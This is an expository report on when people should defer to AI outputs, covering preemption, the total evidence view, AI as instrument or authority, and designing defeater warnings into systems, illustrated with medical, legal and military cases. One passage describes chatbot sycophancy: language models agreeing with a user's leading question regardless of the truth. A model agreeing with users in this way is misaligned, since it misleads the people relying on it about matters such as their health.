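Another of Lackey's cases resembles that of a doctor with an unexplained AI output. Matilda, an oncologist, has the day off when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reads them and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda passes this on to the patient. Lackey grants that Matilda may know the diagnosis is right, but thinks she should not assert it as an expert, because she can't answer questions about it. She would be no better able to answer them if an image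 classifier had made the diagnosis.

Lackey also thinks people can choose advisors by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen, even when they can't tell which advisor is more reliable. This seems risky for chatbot users, since a chatbot can be clear and patient while giving a wrong answer.

Katherine Dormandy's argument against preemption concerns people who already agree with the authority. As Jäger presents it, a person's own reason R for a hypothesis H can add support to the authority's verdict V:

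p(H | V & R) > p(H | V)

If the user in the worked example who is right 80% of the time also sees a tumour, the combined odds are 19 × 4, or 76 to 1, and the probability of a tumour rises from 95% to 98.7%. Someone who preempts has to ignore this extra support. Dormandy would count it, but she thinks reasons against the verdict lose their force once a genuine authority has given one. Lackey and Lange would count reasons against the verdict too.

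Jäger's own argument is that a good teacher usually wants pupils to understand which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than swap their answer for the teacher's. Pupils can't understand this if they have set all their reasons aside.

### Three objections that AI makes worse

Lange takes three objections to preemption by human experts and argues that each is stronger against preemption by AI.

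The objection from uncritical deference is that authorities can overlook things that laypeople know. Lange thinks an AI system's success can hide such gaps, so users may end up worse off than if they had relied on a human whose mistakes are easier to notice. This can happen even when the AI is more accurate. Suppose a human expert is right on 920 of 1,000 cases, and the user notices and corrects half of the 80 mistakes without changing any correct answers. The user is then right on 960. If an AI system is right on 950 cases and the user never notices its mistakes, the user is right on only 950.

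Lackey raises the objection from entrenchment. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are the best guide to the truth, because the group shaped the beliefs behind that judgment. Preemption then seems to make it rational for that person to believe the leaders. Jäger answers that the objection works only if believing someone to be an authority is enough to make them one. If an authority must actually be better placed to reach the truth, the leaders don't qualify, though people will still choose the wrong authorities in practice. Lange thinks AI makes such mistakes harder to detect, because algorithms can shape what users see and believe without their noticing.

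Weighing the evidence may not solve this problem. If the same system gives a user an answer and selects the articles the user checks it against, a user who carefully weighs everything will still go wrong. To avoid this, the user needs some evidence that the system did not select.

The remaining objection is that preemption makes people give up good grounds for their beliefs. With AI, they may get no other reasons in return, as Lange's example of the doctor with an unexplained verdict showed. Lackey adds that people who rely on an authority alone have little need to gather evidence, and may be left with almost none if they later reject the authority. For example, a lawyer who has accepted a research system's answers for a year without opening the cases will have no other evidence if the system turns out to be unreliable. As a defender of preemption can point out, the lawyer was free to read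 the cases all along, but had less reason to if the cases could not affect what to believe.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange proposes a rule for users deciding whether to believe what an AI authority reports. They should defer unless the question lies outside the domain for which the system was validated, evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. In those cases they should withhold or revisit their deference, which need not mean overriding the system. Lange notes that the defeaters may be rebutting or undercutting but doesn't match these types to the four conditions. This report uses invented cases to do so.

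A domain mismatch is an undercutting defeater. Suppose a solicitor uses a system that its developer tested only on English leases. The solicitor asks about the lease of a shop in Glasgow, and the system answers that the tenant can leave without giving notice. Scots law governs the lease, so the solicitor has lost the reason to trust the answer, but the answer may still be correct. To notice the problem, the solicitor must know both what the developer tested the system on and that the lease is Scottish. The lease gives the shop's address, but the limits of the testing may be much harder to find.

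Signs of bias or recurring error are also undercutting defeaters, but they can weaken one kind of output much more than another. For example, a system might miss 5% of melanomas on light skin and 60% of those on dark skin, and wrongly report melanoma in 5% of harmless moles on both. When it labels a mole on dark skin harmless, the likelihood ratio in favour of "harmless" is only 95/60, or about 1.6, compared with 19 on light skin. When it reports melanoma on dark skin, the ratio in favour of melanoma is still 40/5, or 8. A dermatologist who knows about the bias should therefore distrust a "harmless" result on dark skin far more than a report of melanoma.

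Few dermatologists could discover this bias from their own patients, because they would have to learn what each mole turned out to be and count the system's mistakes on dark skin separately. Small counts can also mislead. A system that is right 95% of the time will, by chance, make three or more mistakes in 20 cases about 7.5% of the time.

Disagreement from a comparably reliable source is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the output is false. Suppose an AI system that is right 95% of the time classifies a tissue sample as cancer, and an equally accurate specialist pathologist calls it harmless. If their errors are independent and the probability of cancer was 50% beforehand, it is 50% again after both verdicts. The patient's doctor has to know roughly how accurate the pathologist is, and that the pathologist examined the same tissue and formed an opinion without relying on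 the system.

The phrase "comparably reliable" leaves out sources that are weak individually but strong together. Three pathologists who are each right 80% of the time have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, if their errors are independent. This exceeds the AI's 19, so the AI would be right only 23% of the time when all three disagree with it. Lange's condition should cover groups like this as well as single authorities.

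Lackey thinks preemption has no good answer when authorities conflict, because choosing between their verdicts would mean weighing them. A defender of preemption can reply that a verdict replaces only the layperson's own reasons on the question. The layperson may still compare the authorities' records, and can suspend judgment if the records are equally good.

Evidence that the AI did not consider usually rebuts its conclusion, though it can also undercut it. Suppose a legal AI reads a client's file and concludes that it is too late to sue over a debt. The lawyer knows of a letter, missing from the file, in which the debtor admitted owing the money. In many jurisdictions, a written admission restarts the time limit, so the letter is a reason to think the conclusion is false. The lawyer needs to know both that the AI never received the letter and why the letter matters. If the lawyer had instead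 learned that half of the file had failed to upload, that would have undercut the conclusion without supporting a different one.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that users who completely trust how an advisor handles evidence should believe what they expect the advisor would believe if given their extra evidence too. Users may have to guess what a human expert would believe, but the lawyer can give the system the letter and ask again, which is one of the responses Lange suggests. An image classifier may be unable to take a letter as input, in which case the user must judge what difference the letter makes.

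Users may also be unsure whether an authority considered their reasons. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. The instructor knew the route by heart, but Jäger thinks the story suggests that the instructor did not know the trainee's reasons, which may have been good.

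### Preemption with exceptions

Lange's rule comes close to preemption with exceptions. Grundmann already exempts questions outside the expert's domain and evidence the expert hasn't considered, and allows laypeople to appeal to other experts. Recurring errors are a reason to doubt that a system is an authority, so preemption wouldn't require users to defer to its verdicts either.

Constantin and Grundmann add that a question falls outside the authority's domain when the layperson has an equally good way to answer it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, a layperson can look up and check. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority even if the layperson saw the comet and confirmed the prediction. The objection seems less serious under Grundmann's later definition, which ties authority to a method, because the astronomer remains the authority on predicting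 comets.

Whether a user's own reading of evidence the AI has already seen should count remains in dispute. A radiologist who looks at the same scan as the AI and sees no tumour has no new evidence. If none of Lange's other conditions applies either, the radiologist defers under Lange's rule. But Lange also defines the AI's output as a reason to combine with the user's own reasons, which seem to include the radiologist's reading. The rule and the definition are compatible if the rule determines only which answer to believe and the user's own reading still affects how confidently to believe it.

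### The same answer with different confidence

In the worked example, both views imply that the user, who is 80% accurate, should follow the AI, which is 95% accurate. After a disagreement, a user who preempts stays 95% confident in the AI's answer, while one who weighs both readings is 83% confident.

The 95% is an average over all the scans. On the 770 of 1,000 scans where the user and the AI agree, the AI is right on 760, or 98.7%. A user who is 95% confident every time is therefore not confident enough when they agree with the AI and too confident in it when they disagree. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the truth (lower is better), is 0.0475 for the user who preempts and about 0.043 for the one who weighs.

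The difference can change a decision when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the AI finds no tumour but the user sees one. A user who preempts puts the probability of a tumour at 5%, while a user who weighs puts it at 17%. A biopsy is worth ordering at 5% only if missing a tumour is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, but at 17% it need only be more than 4.75 times as bad.

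If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the user who preempts sends the patient home and the user who weighs orders the biopsy. In 1,000 disagreements of this kind, about 174 patients have a tumour. Sending everyone home does as much harm as 1,740 unnecessary biopsies, while ordering a biopsy for everyone leads to only 826. The two users act differently only when missing a tumour is between 4.75 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

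A defender of preemption might try to reach the 83% figure from the hospital's records instead. If they show that the AI is right in only 83% of its disagreements with this radiologist, the radiologist could treat that as a fact about the AI's reliability, not as evidence from the scan. Grundmann already lets the independent answers of many laypeople outweigh an expert's, even when each layperson is only 51% accurate. It would be odd to count their opinions but ignore the user's own, which at 80% accuracy carries as much weight as about 35 of theirs. But if preemption lets the user's opinion count in these ways, it differs very little from the total evidence view.

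### Counting the same evidence twice

The main objection to counting the user's reading is that the AI has already considered the scan, so the user would be counting it twice. Users can make this mistake. Suppose an AI system combines a scan and a blood test. The scan puts the odds of a disease at 4 to 1, and the test triples them to 12 to 1, which is the correct answer and a probability of 92%. A doctor who sees the high test result and triples the odds again gets 36 to 1, or 97%. The extra confidence is unjustified because the AI's answer already included the test.

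Jäger replies that a reason is different from the fact that an authority believes something partly because of it, so the two might support each other. This doesn't help the doctor who counted the blood test twice. The reply works better when the user has interpreted the evidence separately, since the user's interpretation can reveal a mistake in the AI's. How much it reveals depends on whether the user tends to be right where the AI is wrong.

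Throughout the table, the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 scans and the user on 800. Only the overlap between their mistakes changes.

| AI's 50 mistakes that the user reads correctly | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 230 | 190 | 83% |
| 25 | 200 | 175 | 88% |
| 8 | 166 | 158 | 95% |
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 100% |

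The top row is the worked example, with independent errors. Preemption gives the right confidence when the user reads about 8 of the AI's 50 mistakes correctly, because such a user disagrees with the AI at about the same rate whether it is right or wrong. If the user never catches a mistake, disagreement is evidence that the AI is right. A hospital could find out which row describes its staff by having them read old scans without the AI's output, then comparing their answers and the AI's with the eventual diagnoses.

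In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz define authority and preemption within the formal set-up of Grundmann and colleagues. They then add assumptions from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, and derive that preemption is false. A defender of preemption could reject the added assumptions. That may be harder for Zagzebski, whose track-record argument already relies on reliability, than for Constantin and Grundmann, who argue from undercutting defeat.

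### Evidence about one's own mistakes

Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, argues that the total evidence view can't explain why people should sometimes doubt their own correct reasoning. In one case, Judith does a calculation perfectly and then learns that she has probably taken a drug that impairs her thinking, so she should become less confident in her answer. But her calculation is conclusive evidence for the answer, even when combined with the news about the drug. Since the news can't outweigh the calculation, Grundmann concludes that it must be a reason to set the calculation aside.

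A radiologist could face a similar problem. If a scan in fact shows healthy lungs, and the radiologist counts what it shows at full strength, then no warning from an AI system would give the radiologist reason to doubt. The worked example avoids this by treating the radiologist's reading as the opinion of someone who is right 80% of the time. In a case where two friends divide a restaurant bill and get different answers, Grundmann himself accepts that the fact that a competent person reached an answer is further evidence for it, and that counting this fact isn't double-counting.

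This version of the total evidence view is partly in line with preemption. However obvious an answer looks to the radiologist, it gets extra weight only if such answers have been right more often in the past. Suppose the radiologist is right on 80% of all scans but on 97% of those that look obvious. The ratio for an obvious-looking scan is then 97/3, or about 32. If the AI is still right on 95% of these scans and the two make mistakes independently, the radiologist should believe their own reading over the AI's.

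## The view that AI systems are instruments and not authorities

Preemption and the total evidence view are both accounts of how people should respond to an authority, so applying either to AI assumes that an AI system can be an authority. Some philosophers deny this. If they are right, AI systems are closer to instruments such as thermometers. A user who agrees with these philosophers may still follow a system's output nearly every time, but will have somewhat different things to check.

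### Why accuracy may not make an expert

Bjerring and Busch think that people should align with an AI system once it outperforms them. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) deny that accuracy makes an AI system an expert. They work within virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities and character of the person who has it. On their account, an expert must understand the subject and exercise intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. According to a summary of the paper by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they still accept that AI can hold "weak authority" in certain contexts.

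A student who has memorised the answers to past exam papers may score 95% on a test drawn from them, but nobody would call the student an expert, because they can't explain why an answer is right or notice that a misprint has made a question unanswerable. The second failing matters more for defeaters. A doctor who understands blood chemistry will notice a test result that no living patient could have, while a system without that understanding may turn it into an ordinary-looking score and leave the user to notice the problem.

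But the comparison doesn't fit every system. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who describes expertise as including a capacity to reach true answers to new questions. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, seems to have that capacity, whether or not it has beliefs. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that correct answers don't prove understanding. But laypeople mostly judge human experts by their answers too, so by that standard they would need some other sign that a human expert understands.

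Ferrario and colleagues also argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own work forms a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer is then owed to the hybrid. This gives patients a defeater that doesn't depend on the system's accuracy. If a patient learns that the doctor started using the system yesterday and simply reads out its results, the patient has reason to doubt that the doctor and the system form a hybrid expert.

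### Indifference to truth and responsibility for mistakes

*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) gives two arguments against treating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as authorities. One is that if they are "bullshit machines", they don't deserve the respect that people owe an authority. Wyatt explains in *Output first* that most people in this debate take their idea of bullshit from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar wants to hide the truth, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what it is.

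The German philosopher Rico Hauswald, whom Mizrahi was criticising, replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with a paper whose title asks why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. The question is a good one, because a thermometer can be reliable without caring about the truth. Indifference to the truth is a bad sign in a person because there may be nothing else to keep what they say accurate, but training and testing can keep a machine's outputs accurate. Wyatt proposes judging language models by the quality of their outputs instead.

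Indifference may still help users predict where a model will go wrong. Suppose a model's training rewarded convincing answers, and its trainers checked the facts only on common questions. The model will probably do worst on questions where a false answer looks as good as a true one, such as which page of an obscure book a quotation comes from. A user who knows how the model was trained has an undercutting defeater for its answers to such questions.

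Mizrahi also argues that language models can't take responsibility for their outputs. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) goes further and holds that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. If so, a disclaimer could be a defeater. A patient who learns that the maker of a symptom checker refuses to accept responsibility for its results would lose the justification for believing them, however accurate they had been.

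This seems too strong. If an abandoned weather station still transmits, and its readings have matched those of nearby stations for ten years, a hiker has good reason to believe its latest reading, even though nobody takes responsibility for it. Sparrow and colleagues might say that whoever compared the stations has taken responsibility, but the comparison would be equally good evidence if that person refused responsibility. A disclaimer may still be a sign of low reliability, since companies are more willing to take responsibility for products that work.

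### Hauswald's functional account

Mizrahi also sets out the argument that Hauswald started from. An authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice. Language models have no beliefs, so they don't know or understand anything and can't be authorities. But Hauswald noticed that users relate to language models much as novices relate to experts. He saw three ways to resolve this conflict: deny that the models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority.

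Hauswald redefines deferring to a system as taking its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt whatever attitude they suggest. On his account, the outputs must be reliably connected to the truth, but the system needs no beliefs or intentions, so it can fill the role of an authority without having a mind.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's account would make a tree's rings an authority on its age, and so reduce authority to reliability. Hauswald could accept that result or add a condition, for instance that an authority must answer questions. Either way, ring counts have defeaters, and these don't involve disagreeing with anyone. A tree may fail to form a ring in a year of severe drought, so a forester who knows about a drought has reason to think the count is too low.

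Bell would keep the definition as it is and reason about an AI system as if it were a human giving testimony, except where the differences affect the question. When two systems give conflicting recommendations, the user can compare their track records and look for bias, as with two human experts. An AI system's bias may come from gaps in its training data. The user can't ask whether the system is sincere, but has to consider whether someone has hacked it.

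Other philosophers dispute whether the comparison with human experts is sound. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denies that laypeople may trust AI systems and experts blindly just because both are opaque to them. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer that the comparison is only meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. They add that something could be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". If they are right, a user can check an AI system as they would an instrument and still treat it as an authority.

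### How an instrument's reading can mislead

A nurse reads 39.0°C on a patient's thermometer, then learns that it always reads 1.5 degrees too high. The nurse no longer has reason to believe that the patient's temperature is 39.0°C, but now has good evidence that it is 37.5°C. Because this calibration failure produces a constant error, the nurse can correct the reading instead of having to follow or ignore it. If the thermometer were sometimes 1.5 degrees too high and sometimes 1.5 degrees too low, it might be right on average, but the nurse could not correct an individual reading.

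When an AI system is well calibrated, events to which it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If they happen 40% of the time instead, a user who knows this can read 20% as 40%.

An instrument can also work perfectly on the wrong input. If a patient has just finished a hot drink, an oral thermometer may measure the temperature of the mouth correctly and still mislead the nurse about a fever. Similarly, an AI system may accurately describe a scan that someone filed under the wrong patient's name. Retesting the thermometer or the AI system wouldn't reveal these problems, so the user has to know where the input came from.

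Finally, an instrument is accurate only within a certain range. A manufacturer may have tested a clinical thermometer from 35°C to 42°C, and a cook who puts it in an oven shouldn't trust the reading. The manufacturer knows why the thermometer works, so it can predict what will make it inaccurate and can assume that it is accurate between the temperatures at which it was tested. Nobody has a comparable theory of deep neural networks. A network may do well on scans from two hospitals and badly on scans from a third that look the same to a radiologist. Duede, a philosopher of science, argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning can't be reduced to the familiar grounds for trusting instruments or experts. Users can't work out a network's range from how it operates, so they need test results from similar cases.

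Chatbots fit the instrument model less well than scan readers do. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus compares them with more familiar sources of information and concludes that they present a new challenge. People ask them about almost anything, so there may be no test results for the kind of question a user is asking. The way a user asks also affects the answer, because language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy).

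Unlike a thermometer's reading, a chatbot's answer can depend on what the user seems to believe. Suppose a user writes, "This rash is harmless, isn't it?" and the chatbot agrees in 90% of cases where the rash is harmless and 60% of cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so its agreement is weak evidence that the rash is harmless. If the user asks what the rash is without suggesting an answer, the chatbot might call it harmless in 90% of the harmless cases and 15% of the others, which raises the ratio to 6. A user who notices that the first question was leading has found an undercutting defeater, and can ask a neutral question in a new conversation.

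### Trusting an opaque system because it is reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a medical AI system even if nobody can follow how it reaches its results. No human could explain the state of such a system halfway through a calculation or predict what it would do next. Some propose adding a second program to explain the first, for example by showing how the size, shape and colour of a mole led to a diagnosis of melanoma. Durán and Jongsma answer that the second program is opaque too, so the doctor has no better reason to believe its explanation than the first program's diagnosis.

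They propose looking outside the algorithm for evidence that it is reliable, an approach they call computational reliabilism. For instance, a doctor might rely on tests in which the correct diagnoses were already known. This seems right, but it weakens their case against the second program. If testing can show that an opaque diagnostic system is reliable, it may also show that an opaque program describes that system reliably.

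Durán and Jongsma limit their conclusion to when a doctor is justified in believing a result. To be justified in acting on it, the doctor needs reliable knowledge and must also consider what would be desirable for the patient.

Funer accepts that accuracy is often enough, but thinks that for some medical decisions, and perhaps most, doctors must be able to give patients reasons. Another author, London, argues that medicine already uses treatments such as lithium without knowing how they work. Funer replies that statistics describe groups, and a doctor has to interpret them for one person. A patient deciding about a vaccine may want to know what the reported risk of a rare side effect means in her own case. A doctor with only an opaque output can do little more than repeat the number, but knowing how researchers arrived at it would let the doctor help her.

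Much of this is about giving advice, where Durán and Jongsma already agree that reliability isn't sufficient. But the gap between the group and the individual also affects belief. A doctor can't learn from an overall accuracy figure, like the 95% in the portable-scanner example, which facts about a patient would defeat the reason to trust the system.

Philosophers disagree about this. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though such systems are often very reliable. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) argues that trust in an unexplainable system can be appropriate if it has a sound inductive basis, such as the system's long and well-tested record.

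### A clinician and a risk score

In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI system uses a patient's age, heart tracing and blood test to estimate the risk of a heart attack within 30 days. The department sends patients home if their risk is below 5%. The system estimates one man's risk at 4%, but his doctor, looking at the same information, would have said 20%.

If the doctor treats the system as an authority and accepts preemption, the system's 4% estimate replaces her 20%. She sends the man home unless she finds one of the grounds for refusal that preemption allows. If she treats the system as an instrument, she asks whether its inputs were correct, whether the developer tested it on patients like this one, and whether it is well calibrated in her hospital.

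In many situations, a doctor should do the same thing whether she treats the AI system as an instrument or as an authority. If a nurse took a patient's blood too soon after his pain began for the test to show any damage, the doctor should repeat the test, just as she would if a human cardiologist had relied on that sample. If the patient is 24 and the developer tested the system only on patients over 40, he is outside both the instrument's range and the authority's domain.

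She may also take into account a fact that the system didn't have. Suppose the man fainted, and among patients who score 4%, fainting is three times as common in those who go on to have a heart attack as in those who don't. His odds of a heart attack rise from 1:24 to 3:24, a risk of about 11%. She should keep him in hospital whether the system is described as an instrument or an authority.

The advice differs if the system is badly calibrated. Suppose the hospital's records show that, of the last 1,000 patients who scored about 4%, 80 had a heart attack. A doctor who treats the system as an instrument reads the 4% as 8% and keeps the man in hospital. She isn't deferring in Hauswald's sense, because she doesn't adopt the attitude the output suggests. A doctor who preempts could decide that the system is no longer an authority, but to get any use from its output, she would then have to treat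 it as evidence. People correct human experts' estimates in the same way, for instance when they double a builder's estimate of how long a job will take.

The advice may also differ if the doctor can add only her own reading of the same information. Suppose the system is well calibrated, so that 40 of every 1,000 patients who score 4% have a heart attack. Going by her record, she would have worried about 20 of those 40 and 160 of the other 960. Of the 180 patients who worry her, 20 have a heart attack, which is about 11%, so her worry is a good reason to keep the man in hospital.

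On the preemption view, she should ignore the worry if the system is an authority, but on the total evidence view she should count it either way. So in this case, calling the system an instrument makes a difference only to someone who would otherwise have followed the preemption view.

Disagreement with an instrument can call the doctor's competence into question, just as disagreement with an authority can, so the instrument's output is not only evidence about the patient. A father who judges fevers by touch should stop trusting his hand if a good thermometer contradicts him twenty times. This takes a record of results, whereas a cardiologist could show the doctor her mistake on a single occasion by pointing to a change in the heart tracing that she had missed. From a bare score of 4%, she can learn that she may be wrong, but not where to look.

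## The view that defeaters must be designed into the system

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think designers should build warnings about defeaters into the tools people work with. The doctor who sees only a score of 4%, for example, would know what to check if the screen also warned her that the blood test had been done too early. Preemption and the total evidence view both concern what users should do with a defeater they already have, while Buijsman and Veluwenkamp are more worried about users who never get one.

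### Epistemic dependence

They call a user epistemically dependent on a system when the user cannot easily check its outputs independently. This dependence comes in degrees. A recruiter who uses HireVue, software that scores recorded job interviews, could watch the recording but rarely has time. A recruiter who got only the score would be more dependent.

Explaining the system doesn't always make the user less dependent on it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an algorithm that chooses between two answers by flipping a coin. Its user understands it completely but needs outside information to tell whether its answer is right.

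A good track record doesn't solve the problem either, because a recruiter can't tell from it which scores are wrong. Many recruiters don't even know how often the scores are right, because they never find out how the candidates they rejected would have done. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that trust should depend on whether users are in a position to know that an output is correct. A high proportion of correct outputs isn't enough for that, since a model may rely on the wrong features or do worse in some settings.

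Buijsman and Veluwenkamp connect this to a debate about what people may base their decisions on. On a popular view, people should act on a claim only if they know it is true. Nobody can know something false, so a recruiter who rejects a good candidate because of a wrong score has broken this norm, however good the system's record. Other philosophers require only justified belief, so the recruiter may have done nothing wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp reply that the purpose of these systems is to produce good decisions. Their argument seems better, because the candidate loses the job whether or not anyone is to blame.

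They conclude that the wider system, meaning the people, institutions and machines that together produce a decision, should look for defeaters and show them to the user. They would also welcome more accurate algorithms, but don't expect these to remove the problem soon. Some users may need something simpler, such as more time. The recruiter's defeaters are already in the recording, so ten more minutes per candidate might help more than a new warning.

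### Petrov and the USS Vincennes

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's example of a user who got it right is Stanislav Petrov, who judged the Soviet missile alarm of 1983 to be false. In their account, the warning system moved from reporting a launch to reporting a missile strike, which signalled the highest level of certainty. Petrov had about 25 minutes before a missile could land, and he decided after five. Ground radar had detected nothing, but it could not have detected a real missile that early. The lack of a detection was equally probable with or without an attack, so it was not evidence either way.

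Petrov doubted the alarm because of the small number of missiles and his own distrust of the warning system. The system gave him neither of these grounds. An officer who trusted it more would have had little reason to doubt the alarm. A designer could have added a countdown to the moment when radar would first be able to detect a missile, so that the officer knew when a lack of radar detections would start to be evidence of a false alarm.

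Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use the USS Vincennes as an example of a failure. On 3 July 1988, the American warship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's equipment first identified the plane as civilian. It then returned a military identification because an operator had forgotten to reset its range and it had picked up a plane on the ground at an Iranian base. The crew member who checked the log of commercial flights missed the entry while working in a dark room on a sharply turning ship, with four time zones to keep track of. Other screens showed that the plane was climbing, but they were far from the one the crew used to track its path.

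Historical sources confirm that the crew had the altitude wrong, and one describes a possible cause. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Captain Rogers asks for an update on track number 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots. That was true of the US Navy jet that now had that number. The ship's computer had given Flight 655 a different number, 4131, which came from the radar of another American ship, the USS Sides. The airliner was approaching at 360 knots and climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported the Navy inquiry's finding that the crew had misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing. The change of number could explain at least part of this.

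A message such as "Track 4474 is now a different aircraft. Your earlier contact is now 4131" would have been an undercutting defeater for the report that the airliner was descending. Displaying the altitude beside the new number would also have supplied the rebutting defeater.

A rebutting defeater also existed on the Sides. Its captain, Carlson, saw a steady climb and none of the electronic emissions of an F-14 fighter, and judged the contact to be an airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command records that he didn't pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture. A designer could prevent this by having the ships share their assessments automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether to send one.

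The Pentagon blamed the crew less than Buijsman and Veluwenkamp do. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral Crowe lists the crew's mistakes but says Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed". The covering memo to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directed the regional commander to withdraw an administrative censure.

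The two cases don't show how often designed defeaters would help, since Buijsman and Veluwenkamp chose them for their outcomes and only one of the crews was in combat. But the Vincennes case does show that having a defeater somewhere in the room isn't enough. Its designers had provided for a flight log and an altitude reading, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out, but the crew needed them on the screen they were already watching.

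### Five sources of error

Engineers often look for weaknesses in a product by listing the ways it could fail, how likely and serious each failure would be, and what could prevent it. They call this Failure Mode and Effects Analysis. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose doing the same for the information an AI system gives its users. They list five reasons an output may be wrong, though they don't claim the list is complete, and one mistake can have several causes.

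**General inaccuracy.** A system that is right in 90% of cases will still get some ordinary cases wrong. In one example, an image classifier labels the animal in a video as a cat. The screen could highlight the pixels that most influenced the label, and if these show grass, the user has an undercutting defeater. It could also show a low confidence figure. For a rebutting defeater, a separate program could analyze the soundtrack and display "Barking detected".

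Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, the classifier is right 90% of the time on both, and the sound program reports barking in 80% of dog videos and 2% of cat videos. If the classifier says "cat", that favours a cat by 9 to 1, but a report of barking favours a dog by 40 to 1. If the programs make mistakes independently, there is about an 82% chance that the animal is a dog. The barking is useful because it is information the classifier didn't have.

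A program can check for covariate shift by comparing each new case with the training data, and display a warning such as "This scan is unlike those used to train the system". Because it compares only inputs, it can miss concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome has changed. For example, a system that estimates job seekers' chances of finding work may be out of date if the government has started a programme for people with certain skills since the system was trained. An eligible job seeker's file would not look unusual, so someone who knows about the programme has to add a message such as "Eligible for a scheme that began after the last update". This message is a rebutting defeater for a low estimate.

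**Missing features.** Some American employment services estimated people's chances of finding work using only their occupation, education, employment history and county. A job seeker who had learned to code at home might be more employable than the estimate suggested, and one who cared for a sick parent might be less so. The screen could list the facts the system used, followed by the question "Is there anything else that affects this person's ability to work?" Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest asking the job seeker, because they doubt that officials would often spot the missing facts themselves.

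**Bias.** Suppose a hiring system rejects a woman after recommending a man with the same qualifications. The screen could show both results side by side. It could also show a "flipset", a list of changes that would reverse the output, and warn the recruiter if changing only the applicant's gender would be enough. An unfair output isn't necessarily inaccurate, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that features such as gender usually have no causal connection with what the system is supposed to predict, so relying on them is a sign of faulty reasoning.

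They classify the flipset as a rebutting defeater, but it seems closer to an undercutting one. If the output depends on gender, the recruiter has reason to doubt how the system reached it. The woman may still be unsuitable, in which case recommending the man was the mistake. The recruiter should assess her again instead of simply reversing the rejection.

A system may have learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that exists in its data but reflects no real dependence in the world. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention software said to predict criminality from photographs of faces. They know of no tool that would reliably detect such a problem, and they advise designers to consult the scientific literature before building anything. A notice that no scientific evidence supports the method would undercut every output, so an agency with reason to display it should not be using the system.

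### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp test their proposal on a scandal that contributed to the Dutch cabinet's resignation in 2021. The tax authority had wrongly treated many parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. Its benefits department, Toeslagen, used an algorithm to help choose whom to check. Official documents now give a fuller account of that algorithm than Buijsman and Veluwenkamp had.

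In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, wrote that Toeslagen used the model from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, before Toeslagen paid out rent and childcare benefits, the model gave every new or changed application a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff had trained it on thousands of applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model used facts such as income, debts, the number of children and the distance from home to the childcare provider. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Toeslagen sent officials as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to review.

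The officials did not know the score or the reason for the selection. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, also concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that officials could not see which facts had produced a score. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, managers had deliberately given the officials as little information as possible.

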